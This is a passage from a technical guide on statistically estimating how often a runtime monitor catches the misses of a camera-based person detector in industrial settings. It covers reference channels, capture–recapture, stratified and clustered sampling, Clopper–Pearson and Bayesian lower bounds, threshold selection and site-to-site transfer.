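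Reviewers also have to check frames with and without alarms equally thoroughly. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. A site would make this mistake if people watched the video of every alarm but only an automatic search checked the frames without alarms.

### When the reference channel is blind too

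Weighting corrects for frames that nobody reviewed, but not for misses that reviewers can't see. A lidar may miss the same distant or half-hidden people that the camera misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and compared both with the human labels. Both detectors found 28.4 percent of the labelled pedestrians, only the camera detector found 13.7 percent, only the lidar detector found 20.8 percent, and neither found 37.1 percent.

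If the lidar detector were used as the reference channel for the camera detector, it would reveal only 36 percent of the missed pedestrians (20.8 out of 57.9). It finds 67 percent of the pedestrians that the camera detector finds, so it performs worse on the ones the evaluator needs it to find. Short distances are easier, and within 10 metres it finds 72 percent of the objects of all kinds that the camera detector misses. That figure is more relevant for a robot arm.

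The measured catch rate will be too high if the people who are hard for the reference to detect are also hard for the monitor. Suppose the detector misses 100 people and the reference reveals 36 of those misses. If the monitor catches 30 of those 36 but only 20 of the other 64, the evaluator will report a catch rate of 83 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent.

A second neural network on the same camera is an even weaker reference. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021 study) found that redundant networks make correlated errors, even when the researchers trained them to behave independently or gave them different simulated sensors. Work by Penquitt and colleagues on KITTI suggests how many people such a reference can miss. Through careful relabelling, they found 330 pedestrians whom the original labels omitted or misplaced. The detector Cascade R-CNN could find at most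 260 of them, and YOLOX at most 186. When the team included very small figures, up to 66 percent were not found.

Human labels have gaps as well. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) had experts check samples from four well-known datasets for overlooked objects of any kind. The original labels lacked between 11 and 41 percent of the objects. (The highest figure, for KITTI, includes areas that the original annotators deliberately left out.) After the images were relabelled, with three rounds of searching for each type of object, between 4 and 12 percent were still missing. Most of the objects overlooked in the original labels were small, partly hidden or in a crowd, which are also common reasons for a detector to miss a person. A check of 200 images from the earlier relabelling of KITTI, which covered only people, suggested that it had missed only about 0.5 percent of pedestrians. Annotators for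 a person detector should therefore probably search only for people.

The best reference for where people are fails for different reasons than the detector does. In a staged trial, the script gives the actors' positions. On site, workers could wear radio tags, which work regardless of pose or clothing but would miss a visitor without one. The reference must also not share its evidence with the monitor. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the lidar detects a person whom the camera detector doesn't, and the evaluator uses the same lidar to find misses, the monitor will catch every miss in the test by construction.

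### Estimating the misses that nobody found

With two reference channels, an evaluator can estimate how many misses both overlooked. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch on one day and see how many of those caught on another day already have a mark. If reference A finds *a* misses, reference B finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

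*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

If B finds half of the misses that A found, it presumably finds about half of all misses, so the total is about twice the number B found.

A catch rate needs one estimate for the caught misses and another for the uncaught ones. Here is an invented example:

| | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Different misses found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
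| Uncaught | 16 | 15 | 6 | 25 | 40 |

The monitor caught 50 of the 75 misses actually found, or 67 percent, but its catch rate is 60 percent when calculated from the estimated totals. The estimate increases the uncaught group more because the two references overlap less in that group.

The method assumes that the references are independent, so that B is no more likely to find a miss that A found than any other miss. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which derives the estimate and its uncertainty for two searchers, also cautions against the calculation's assumption that every item is equally easy to find. Some people are harder to find than others, and if both references find upright workers in good light and overlook those in dark corners, their overlap is large and the estimate is too low.

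Cao and colleagues' results show how far off the estimate can be, because the labels give the true share of objects that neither detector found. The last column of the table below gives the estimate of that share, calculated only from the three columns for objects that at least one detector found.

| Labelled objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Estimate for "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
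| Pedestrians, all distances | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 10.0 |
| All objects, up to 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| All objects, 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 5.6 |
| All objects, 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 6.9 |
| All objects, beyond 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 3.7 |

For pedestrians, the estimate is barely a quarter of the true number. If distance makes some objects hard for both detectors, grouping the objects by distance should improve the estimate, but it is still too low in every band. It is closest within 10 metres, where the true number is 2.6 times the estimate.

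The misses in *Failing to Learn* have a similar problem. For one detector on KITTI, tracking flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo comparison flagged 1,509, with 493 in common. The formula estimates about 4,090 missed cars, compared with 2,351 flagged by at least one method. But the flags are predicted errors, and false ones can inflate the estimate because the two methods are unlikely to agree on them. Cars that the detector never marked can lower it because both methods overlook them.

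Medicine has had more success with the method. Goldberg and Wittes (1978) applied it to a breast cancer screening programme, and long-term follow-up of the participants supported its usefulness. The method needs at least two independent ways of detecting the disease. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) reports that the data often contradict this assumption. It proposes estimators that allow the two tests to be associated, provided the association is the same in people with and without the disease. For vehicles, *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of redundant sensors, an approach Berk (2018) had outlined. Its estimates came close to the true reliabilities on Waymo data but were not robust to changes in the settings.

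For a person detector, capture–recapture is best used to warn that the test set is incomplete. A large estimate of undiscovered misses shows this, but a small estimate is only weak evidence that the set is complete, because two references that omit the same people would also give a small estimate.

### Sorting misses by cause

A searched or staged test set will not contain the causes of misses in the proportions that occur on site. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the misses into groups, or strata, and measuring the catch rate in each. If stratum *h* accounts for a share *w*ₕ of the misses on site and the monitor catches a fraction *C*ₕ of them, the overall catch rate is the sum of *w*ₕ × *C*ₕ.

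Suppose a team stages 100 misses for each of three causes. The monitor catches 90 of the misses caused by crouching, 40 of those caused by carrying boxes and 50 of those caused by fire protection suits, or 60 percent overall. If boxes cause 75 percent of the misses on site, crouching 20 percent and suits 5 percent, the catch rate there would be about 50 percent. When misses are rare, it is hard to estimate reliably what share each cause accounts for. Without those shares, the evaluator can still report the lowest rate, here 40 percent, because no mixture of these three causes could give a lower one.

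Visible causes of misses are a natural starting point. Kurzidem and colleagues group them into occlusion, unusual poses and unexpected appearance. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) computes a separate miss rate for each pose and degree of occlusion. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes pedestrians hidden by other pedestrians from those hidden by objects.

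But two misses that look alike can come from different parts of the network, and a monitor that reads the network's internal values may catch only one of them. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses to the step that failed. Many detectors start with many candidate regions, then adjust each region's edges and score it for each class, including "background". They then remove duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box among those that overlap. Failures in these steps produce misses through five mechanisms, and the right-hand column shows each one's share for Faster R-CNN on COCO, counting all types of object.

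| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No candidate region fits the object | 20.0% |
| Regressor | A region fits, but the adjustment moves it off the object | 2.5% |
| Interclass classification | The region fits but gets the wrong class | 12.2% |
| Background classification | The region fits but scores as background | 58.2% |
| Classifier calibration | A badly placed box with a higher score displaces the good one | 7.1% |

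The mechanisms differ in how dangerous they are. In the last one, a box remains near the person, so a robot arm would often stop anyway. Confusing a person with another class is harmless unless the machine treats that class differently from people, as the Fraunhofer arm does with vehicles.

Misses also differ in what a monitor can use to catch them. When Faster R-CNN misclassified an object as background, its earlier stage had still marked the region as likely to contain something. Miller and colleagues suggest using this as a warning signal. A monitor that caught 90 percent of such misses and no others would catch 52 percent of all misses on COCO.

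The same monitor would score about 75 percent on images from robots exploring underground, where background classification caused 83 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses. It would do much worse on a third dataset, recorded by a humanoid robot while somebody turned objects in front of it, because most misses there came from confusing one class with another. Miller and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms behind misses on benchmark datasets don't reliably indicate those in images collected by robots. The comparison is imperfect because the underground detectors were trained on different data, and the humanoid's objects were books, bottles and cups. Even so, a catch rate measured on public photographs could be much too high or too low for a production hall.

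An evaluator can therefore stratify misses mainly by visible cause, since a site can at least estimate how often each cause occurs, and record the mechanism of each miss. If most staged misses of crouching workers are proposal failures but most of those in the site's logs are background errors, the staged trials are producing the wrong kind of miss. The five mechanisms apply to detectors that start from a grid of candidate boxes, so other detectors, such as DETR, would need a different scheme.

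### Keeping training and test misses apart

Many monitors learn from examples of misses, so a monitor's developers and its evaluator want the same scarce examples. The evaluator should set the test misses aside before the developers see any of them.

Keser and Knoll use three separate sets of images. They train the detector on the first, collect its errors on the second to train the monitor, and test the monitor on the third. The second set is necessary because a detector makes fewer and less typical errors on the images it was trained on. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) trained a traffic sign detector and its monitor on the same images. They tested both on other images, where the monitor caught 80 percent of the misses it was scored on, with a precision of about 90 percent. But the monitor examines only regions where the detector's internal values are high,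 and the scoring seems to cover only those regions. If so, the catch rate excludes any missed sign that didn't produce high values.

Separate images are not enough if they show the same event. Frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split would put near copies of the training misses into the test. Cao and colleagues avoid this by keeping all objects from one scene in the same part of the data. For a production hall, the split should go further:

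- **By person.** A monitor might learn to recognize one worker's orange jacket, so no worker or actor should appear in both sets.
- **By day.** Low sun, a dirty lens or a stack of pallets can affect a whole shift.
- **By site.** If the claim is to cover several halls, the test needs halls that contributed nothing to training.

These rules leave much less usable material. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer* keeps whole sequences out of training, which is good practice, but its 1,854 test boxes come from only three scenes. With so few scenes, one unusual scene can dominate the result.

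When there are too few misses for a separate test set, the developers can train a monitor on all days but one, test it on the day left out, and repeat this for every day. Each miss is tested once, but the result describes several slightly different monitors rather than the one that will run on site. The same precautions apply to any offline detector used to find the misses. The developers also should not use the test misses to improve the person detector before the test is over, because the improved version may no longer miss those people.

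## Computing the estimate and its confidence bound

The estimated catch rate is *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of misses in the test and *k* is the number the monitor caught (40/50 in the first example). Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, use the same estimate for computers into which they inject faults. They draw the faults independently and at random, according to how often each occurs in operation. Tests of monitors often lack one or both of these properties, and the calculation must then correct for this.

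Arlat and colleagues also treat coverage as a function of time, measuring the share of faults that the computer has handled within a given delay. An evaluator who records the time of each alarm can likewise report the catch rate for several deadlines from one test.

### The exact lower bound

An assessor mainly needs to know how low the true catch rate could be. A monitor with a true catch rate of 70 percent will still catch 40 or more of 50 misses in about 8 percent of tests. At a true rate of 68.4 percent, the probability of such a result falls to 5 percent, so 68.4 percent is the lower bound at 95 percent confidence for a monitor that caught 40 of 50.

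The method is called Clopper–Pearson, after the statisticians who published it in 1934. The lower bound *L* is the catch rate at which *k* or more catches would have a probability of exactly 5 percent. The probability of exactly *i* catches is

*n*! / (*i*! × (*n* − *i*)!) × *L*ⁱ × (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

and *L* is the value for which these terms, added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*, equal 0.05. Nobody has to solve this by hand. As Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains, *L* is a quantile of the beta distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate as BETA.INV(0.05, *k*, *n* − *k* + 1).

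If evaluators repeated the whole test many times with new misses, the bound would lie at or below the true catch rate in at least 95 percent of the repetitions, whatever that rate was. Statisticians call this percentage the bound's coverage, which is unrelated to coverage in fault-tolerant computing. Of the methods compared in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021), only Clopper–Pearson strictly guarantees this coverage.

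A claim of the form "at least" needs a one-sided bound, but software often prints a two-sided 95 percent interval instead. For 40 out of 50, that interval is 66 to 90 percent. Its lower end is stricter than necessary because it allows only a 2.5 percent risk of error on each side. Some other two-sided intervals divide the 5 percent unequally. According to *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021), using one end of such an interval as a safety claim carries an unpredictable risk of error, anywhere between 0 and 5 percent.

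### How many misses a claim needs

If the monitor catches every miss, the equation shrinks to *L*ⁿ = 0.05. To claim a catch rate of at least *C*, the evaluator therefore needs enough misses that

*C*ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For high catch rates, this is close to *n* = 3 / (1 − *C*), or about 3,000 misses when *C* is 99.9 percent. The table gives exact numbers for the edges of the diagnostic coverage bands in ISO 13849-1.

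| Claim, at 95% confidence | Misses needed if all are caught | If one goes uncaught | If two go uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The two percentages in such a claim are easy to mix up. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, derives the exact bound correctly, but its summary gives 29 and 46 as the sample sizes for 95 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, when they are the sizes for 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. Supporting the summary's claim would take 45 trials without a failure.

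As with the false-trip test, a good monitor can easily fail the smallest version. A monitor with a true catch rate of 95 percent has a 23 percent chance of catching all 29 misses in the smallest test, but a 41 percent chance of letting through no more than two of 61 in the larger one. The larger test is therefore fairer, if enough misses are available to run it.

The evaluator has to fix the number of misses in the test in advance here too. Suppose the test starts with 29 misses, extends to 46 if the monitor fails to catch one, and extends to 61 if it fails to catch a second. A monitor with a catch rate of exactly 90 percent will then pass 9 percent of the time instead of 5.

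Evaluators of ordinary hardware have neglected these calculations too. *Statistical Fault Injection* criticizes articles on circuits for never quantifying the confidence in results from randomly selected faults, and shows how to calculate how many faults to inject.

### Wilson and Bayesian bounds near 100 percent

Many statisticians consider the exact method too conservative. Garthwaite and colleagues show that with 20 trials, a one-sided bound meant to hold 97.5 percent of the time often holds more than 98.5 percent of the time. This extra coverage makes the intervals wider. According to Thulin, a two-sided exact interval is on average about 1/*n* wider than the usual alternatives, which is two percentage points for 50 misses and a third of a point for 300.

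The simplest alternative is the Wald interval found in introductory textbooks, which is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. It is unsuitable here because the estimated standard error is zero whenever the monitor catches every miss in the sample, so even a sample of one caught miss would give a lower bound of 100 percent.

Wilson's interval also uses a normal curve, but takes the standard error from the catch rate under test instead of the observed one. If all *n* misses are caught, the one-sided bound is *n* / (*n* + 2.71). The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about the catch rate before seeing the results, and updates it with those results. The lower bound is the 5 percent quantile of the updated distribution. The mid-p method follows Clopper–Pearson but counts only half the probability of the observed result.

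The next table shows how many catches in a row each method requires. The last column gives the probability that a monitor with a catch rate of exactly 99 percent makes as many catches in a row as the column before it lists.

| Method | Catches in a row to claim 90% | Catches in a row to claim 99% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 29 | 299 | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 25 | 268 | 6.8% |
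| Mid-p | 22 | 230 | 9.9% |
| Jeffreys | 18 | 191 | 14.7% |

The Jeffreys bound would let an evaluator test with over a third fewer misses, but a monitor right at the limit would pass almost three times as often as the stated confidence suggests. This happens because the Jeffreys prior gives a 6.4 percent probability, before any test, that the catch rate is above 99 percent. A uniform prior, which treats all catch rates as equally likely, gives 1 percent. With the uniform prior, the evaluator needs 28 and 298 catches, one fewer than with the exact method. A Bayesian bound near 100 percent thus depends heavily on the prior, so anyone who reports such a bound should state the prior.

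Wilson's bound is less of a problem. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that the one-sided lower bound is generally too optimistic at low success rates and too cautious at high ones. The 6.8 percent in the table is one exception, where the bound's coverage falls below the stated confidence.

Several sources recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations of language models, and only these two kinds of interval contained the true value about as often as stated in small samples. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) prefers Wilson for most purposes, partly because Bayesian intervals never contain the true value for some combinations of sample size and success rate. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) found that Wilson's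 interval contains the true rate too rarely when that rate is near 0 or 100 percent, and that a Bayesian interval made of the most probable values avoids this problem.

These recommendations mostly concern two-sided intervals and good behaviour on average. A physicist who measures hundreds of efficiencies can accept a few intervals that are too narrow, but a site has one monitor, and the assessor doesn't know whether its catch rate is one for which the interval tends to be too narrow. The particle physics paper calls Clopper–Pearson the correct choice when being conservative is essential, and Thulin mentions that some regulators require exact intervals. Clopper–Pearson is also still in everyday use. For example, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), an AI paper, uses it because normal-curve intervals are too narrow when nearly all trials succeed or nearly all fail.

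Mid-p is the most defensible of the compromises. As the true rate rises, the confidence of any of these methods climbs and drops in a sawtooth pattern. Garthwaite and colleagues prove that mid-p reaches the stated confidence on average within each tooth, for all the usual confidence levels. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) describes another compromise, which relaxes the exact interval using prior beliefs about the rate. It beats Wilson and Jeffreys if the rate is close to 0 or 1, but may do badly elsewhere. Assuming a catch rate close to 1 is a poor choice for a monitor, because the test is supposed to establish that.

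### Misses that come in clusters

All of these bounds assume that misses are independent, but misses in neighbouring frames are not. Counting each frame separately could support a claim that the monitor catches 90 percent of misses, based on only three seconds of footage of one worker crouching by a pallet.

Counting encounters instead of frames removes the worst of this resemblance, but encounters that share a worker, a shift or a hall can still be alike. Survey statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if misses in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if the monitor always catches either all the misses in a cluster or none of them. For example, suppose the monitor lets through 20 percent of misses overall and ρ = 0.5. If one miss in a cluster goes uncaught, each other miss in that cluster has a 60 percent chance of going uncaught.

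With *m* misses in each cluster, the variance of the estimated catch rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of misses divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent misses that would be equally informative. Using the effective numbers of misses and catches in the beta formula gives an approximate lower bound.

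The lidar test by Yatbaz and colleagues has 918 error frames in 150 scenes, an average of 6.12 per scene. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3.56, and the 918 frames would be equivalent to about 258 independent frames. For a monitor that caught all 918, the lower confidence bound would be 99.7 percent if the frames were independent, but 98.8 percent with an effective sample size of 258, which is too low to support a claim of 99 percent.

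The effective number is probably even lower than 258, because that figure is based on error frames being spread evenly over all 150 scenes, and many scenes may contain none. If only 60 scenes contained errors, each would have 15.3 on average, and the effective number would fall to 113. When clusters differ in size, *m* should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of misses, which gives large clusters more weight than the plain average does.

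The spreads that Yatbaz and colleagues report don't include this uncertainty, as they point out. AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.003 across their three training runs, which were scored on the same test scenes, and this is far too small to use as the margin of error. AUROC was 0.736 on the validation scenes and 0.704 on the test scenes, a gap about ten times that standard deviation. They attribute the gap to variation between scenes, though part of it may come from their use of the validation scenes to tune the monitor.

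Staged trials have the same problem because they use few actors. If ten actors produce 299 misses and ρ is only 0.1, the effective number of misses is 77. If the monitor catches them all, the bound is 96 percent instead of 99. In that case the evaluator also can't estimate ρ from the data, because there are no monitor failures to compare across actors. The evaluator has to assume a value, perhaps from a pilot test at a less sensitive threshold, and report that it was assumed.

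If some misses went uncaught, the evaluator can use the cluster bootstrap, which doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The evaluator draws whole clusters from the test at random, with replacement, until the new set has as many clusters as the original. The evaluator then calculates the new set's catch rate, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the 5th percentile of the results as the lower bound.

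A hypothetical test has ten shifts with ten misses in each. The monitor catches every miss in nine of the shifts and none in the tenth, when low sun shines into the lens.

| Method | Lower bound for a measured rate of 90% |
|---|---|
| Exact bound, 100 misses treated as independent | 84% |
| Bootstrap over shifts | 70% |
| Exact bound, each shift counted as one result (9 of 10) | 61% |

In this extreme case ρ is 1, so the test effectively has ten independent results and the last row is the correct one. The bootstrap makes most of the needed correction, but its bound is still too optimistic because ten shifts are too few to show how much shifts can vary. It also gives no useful bound if the monitor caught every miss, since every resample then has a catch rate of 100 percent.

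The clusters should be the largest units that the claim generalizes over. These may be shifts or workers if the claim is about one hall, but they are halls if it is about many. Three halls are weak evidence for a claim about many, however many misses each one supplies. Even if the monitor did well enough in all three, the exact one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the share of halls where it would do so is 0.05^(1/3), or 37 percent.

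### Weighting strata by misses, not frames

The weight of a stratum is its share of the misses on site, but site managers are more likely to know its share of the operating time. Using operating time as the weight instead can make the estimate badly wrong.

Suppose a site records 90 percent of its frames during the day and 10 percent at night. The detector misses a person in 0.1 percent of day frames and 2 percent of night frames. The monitor catches 95 percent of the daytime misses and 50 percent of the nighttime misses.

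| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Frames with a miss | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Caught | 855 | 1,000 | 1,855 |
| Uncaught | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 |

The catch rate is 1,855 out of 2,900, or 64 percent. Weighting each condition's catch rate by its share of frames gives 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50, or 90.5 percent, which would lead an assessor to expect about 275 uncaught misses instead of 1,045. The error is large because the detector and the monitor perform poorly in the same conditions, and this overlap is likely to be common.

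The weights are also estimates. If the detector's miss rate at night could be between 1 and 3 percent, night could account for 53 to 77 percent of the misses, and the catch rate would fall from 71 to 60 percent as that share rises. A bound that treats the weights as known leaves out this uncertainty. To account for it, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with the least favourable plausible weights, which also gives some protection if the mix of misses changes later.

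### Bounds for stratified tests

For a combined estimate, most people would use a normal approximation. With *w*ₕ for the weight of a stratum, *C*ₕ for its catch rate and *n*ₕ for its number of test misses, the standard error is the square root of the sum of

*w*ₕ² × *C*ₕ × (1 − *C*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

In the example, 100 test misses from the day and 100 from the night would give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and a lower bound of 58 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the night, so additional test misses from the night would reduce it most.

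The approximation fails for monitors that catch nearly every miss. A stratum in which the monitor caught every miss adds nothing to the standard error, as if its catch rate were known to be 100 percent. With 60 misses in a stratum and a true catch rate of 99 percent, this happens more than half the time. Splitting a test into strata makes the problem worse because each stratum has fewer misses.

In the 1990s, researchers in fault-tolerant computing divided the possible faults into classes, injected some from each class, and calculated confidence limits with a normal approximation. In *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) later checked whether the approximation was valid, especially for systems with high coverage, and developed confidence regions that don't need it. Such a region contains every combination of class coverages that is compatible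 with the results, and the lowest overall coverage in the region is the bound. They considered three statistics for deciding compatibility. Only the one they call vectorial was feasible to compute, and it was often more conservative than the other two.

Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*, tried Bayesian methods instead. They calculated the moments of the updated distribution of the coverage (its mean, variance and so on), found the curve with the same moments in a standard family, the Pearson system, and read the confidence limit off that curve. One of their two methods was valid for both of their example systems and much less conservative than the non-Bayesian bounds, but still more conservative than a bound from a simple random sample of all faults. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods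 for stratified fault-injection*, compare both approaches on three example systems. All these systems are hypothetical, so the comparisons show how the methods behave but don't measure how well any real mechanism works.

The same order holds when a test has five equally important strata with 60 misses each and the monitor catches all 300.

- If the 300 misses were a simple random sample, the exact bound would be 99.0 percent.
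- A crude exact method calculates a separate bound for each stratum at 99 percent confidence, so that all five hold together at 95 percent. This gives only 92.6 percent.
- A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior for each stratum gives about 97 percent.

The crude method gives such a low bound because it allows for the samples in all five strata to overstate the catch rate at once. The Bayesian figure is lower than the first because it starts from five separate priors, each with a mean miss rate of one half.

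Stratified tests are therefore an inefficient way to reach a high bound. They are often unavoidable because a random sample of misses would take years to collect, but an evaluator who has one shouldn't split it into strata just to calculate a bound. Survey statisticians have also improved the normal approximation. *One-sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) corrects it for one-sided bounds from stratified samples, and Kott, a statistician at RTI International, describes adjustments for skewed distributions in samples with both strata and clusters.

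### When uncaught misses carry large weights

Reviewers who check every alarm but only a sample of the silent frames have to give each uncaught miss they find a large weight. Webber studied the same problem in legal searches, where lawyers want to know a search program's recall, the share of the relevant documents in a collection that it retrieved. They can't read every document, so they check a sample of the retrieved documents and a sample of the rest.

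In Webber's example, a program retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. Its recall is 25 percent. If reviewers check 100 documents from each group, their recall estimates average 31 percent. About one time in 20, they will find nothing relevant among the unretrieved documents and estimate recall at 100 percent. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system a perverse incentive to use a smaller sample, because it is less likely to include a relevant document that the system missed.

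A lower bound removes this incentive. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 60 of 100 misses, each lasting one frame. Suppose reviewers check 1 percent of the silent frames and find no uncaught miss. There could still be up to 298 uncaught misses, because with 299 the probability of finding none would drop below 5 percent. This is the same calculation as for 299 catches in a row. The catch rate could therefore be as low as 60 out of 358.

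| Silent frames reviewed | Uncaught misses found | Weighted estimate | Uncaught misses there could be | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 298 | 17% |
| 1% | 1 | 37.5% | 472 | 11% |
| 10% | 4 | 60% | 88 | 41% |
| 25% | 10 | 60% | 64 | 48% |

The first row shows that an estimate of 100 percent can mean very little. In the second row, the upper bound is 91 percent, so a review that found one uncaught miss has hardly narrowed the range of possible catch rates. Only the last two rows are of much use. The bounds apply only to the misses in these recordings. A claim about future misses also has to allow for how few misses the recordings contain.

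Webber compared nine ways of calculating an interval for recall. Treating recall as a simple proportion of the relevant documents found was very inaccurate in most conditions, and the normal approximation then in use for legal searches often gave intervals that were too narrow. A Bayesian method worked best in every scenario. To apply it to a monitor, the evaluator would use the reviewers' findings to set up one distribution for the number of real misses among the alarms and another for the number among the silent frames. A computer would draw a number from each, calculate the catch rate, repeat this 40,000 times, and take the interval from the quantiles of the results. Webber developed the method for two-sided intervals and judged it by average performance, so near 100 percent it needs the same caution as the Jeffreys bound.

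### Choosing the threshold or the monitor on the test misses

If an evaluator lowers the threshold until the monitor catches all 20 misses in a test, the measured catch rate is 100 percent by construction. At the same threshold, the catch rate on new misses would average 20/21, or about 95 percent. Yatbaz and colleagues report false alarms at catch rates obtained this way.

The exact lower bound still holds when the threshold is set using the same misses that are used to estimate the catch rate, as long as the misses are independent and the evaluator decides beforehand how many of them the threshold must catch. Catching 20 out of 20 then still supports a claim that the monitor catches at least 86 percent of misses. One very difficult miss will lower the threshold, which protects the catch rate but increases false trips, so the evaluator has to check the false-trip rate again on new recordings.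 The bound no longer holds if the evaluator tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best combination of catch rate and false-trip rate.

Testing several monitors and choosing the best is riskier than testing only one. Suppose ten monitors each catch exactly 90 percent of misses, independently of one another. Any one of them has a 5 percent chance of catching 29 misses in a row, but the chance that at least one of them does is 38 percent. That chance will be lower in practice, because monitors tend to fail on the same difficult misses, but the chosen monitor's result will still be partly luck.

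The same applies to versions of a single monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues rightly kept the test scenes out of training and tuning, but they then compared seven combinations of detector layers on those scenes and took their headline result from the best one. Its AUROC of 0.704 is only 0.010 above the runner-up's, a small lead given that a change of scenes moved the score by 0.032. The comparison is fairer than this suggests, though, because all seven combinations were tested on the same scenes.

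The cleanest remedy is to choose the monitor on one set of misses and measure its catch rate on another. If there are too few misses to split, the evaluator can divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. With ten monitors, each needs a bound at 99.5 percent confidence instead of 95, so claiming a 90 percent catch rate requires 51 catches in a row instead of 29, and claiming 99 percent requires 528 instead of 299. The number of candidates has to include every version tried on those misses, not just the ones in the final comparison.

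## Whether the figure holds for artificial misses, new sites and retrained detectors

A confidence bound accounts for chance in which misses were tested, but it assumes that future misses will be of the same kinds, in the same proportions. That assumption fails if the evaluator tested on artificial misses, if the machine moves to another hall, or if the developers retrain the detector. The monitor's catch rate can then change even if nobody modifies the monitor.

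### The catch rate as an average over the detector's misses

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) models a system in which a primary component does the work and a checker raises an alarm when it classifies the primary's output as wrong. For a given input and a given fault in the primary, the checker either catches the failure or doesn't, so its coverage is 1 or 0. A coverage of 80 percent is an average over many such cases, weighted by how often each occurs. A different primary fails in different cases, which changes the average. Popov and Strigini therefore call the idea of measuring a checker in isolation suspect or meaningless.

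In the production hall, the detector is the primary and the monitor is the checker. Let *Q*(*x*) be the share of encounters that take place in situation *x*, such as a worker crouching in good light. The detector misses the person in a fraction θ(*x*) of those encounters, and the monitor catches a fraction *C*(*x*) of those misses. Then

P(uncaught miss) = P(miss) × (1 − *C̄*) − cov(θ, *C*)

P(miss) is the average of θ(*x*) over all encounters, and *C̄* is the average of *C*(*x*) over all encounters, including those in which the detector finds the person. The first term is what an assessor gets by measuring the two averages separately and multiplying. The covariance corrects for the link between them. To calculate it, take each situation's θ(*x*) minus P(miss), multiply by its *C*(*x*) minus *C̄*, and average the products over all encounters. It is positive if the monitor does better than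 average in the situations that most often defeat the detector, and negative if it does worse there. Dividing by P(miss) gives the catch rate itself:

Catch rate = *C̄* + cov(θ, *C*) / P(miss)

Here is an invented example of a monitor that is good at recognizing a fogged lens and mediocre otherwise.

| Lens | Encounters | Missed by the detector | Caught by the monitor | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
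| Clear | 90,000 | 180 | 72 | 40% |
| Fogged | 10,000 | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Total | 100,000 | 580 | 452 | 78% |

*C̄* is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 95, or 45.5 percent. The second term is the covariance divided by P(miss), 0.00188 / 0.0058, which adds 32.4 percentage points and brings the figure to 78 percent. In the earlier day–night example, the covariance was negative and lowered the figure from 90.5 to 64 percent. Popov and Strigini stress that nobody knows the sign in advance, so an assessor who leaves out the covariance can't assume the result is a cautious bound.

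If the machine moves to a dry hall where the lens never fogs, the catch rate drops to 40 percent. In principle, a change of environment can move the catch rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Popov and Strigini think the extremes are unlikely, but they consider an estimate from an artificial environment useless without an argument about how far off it might be.

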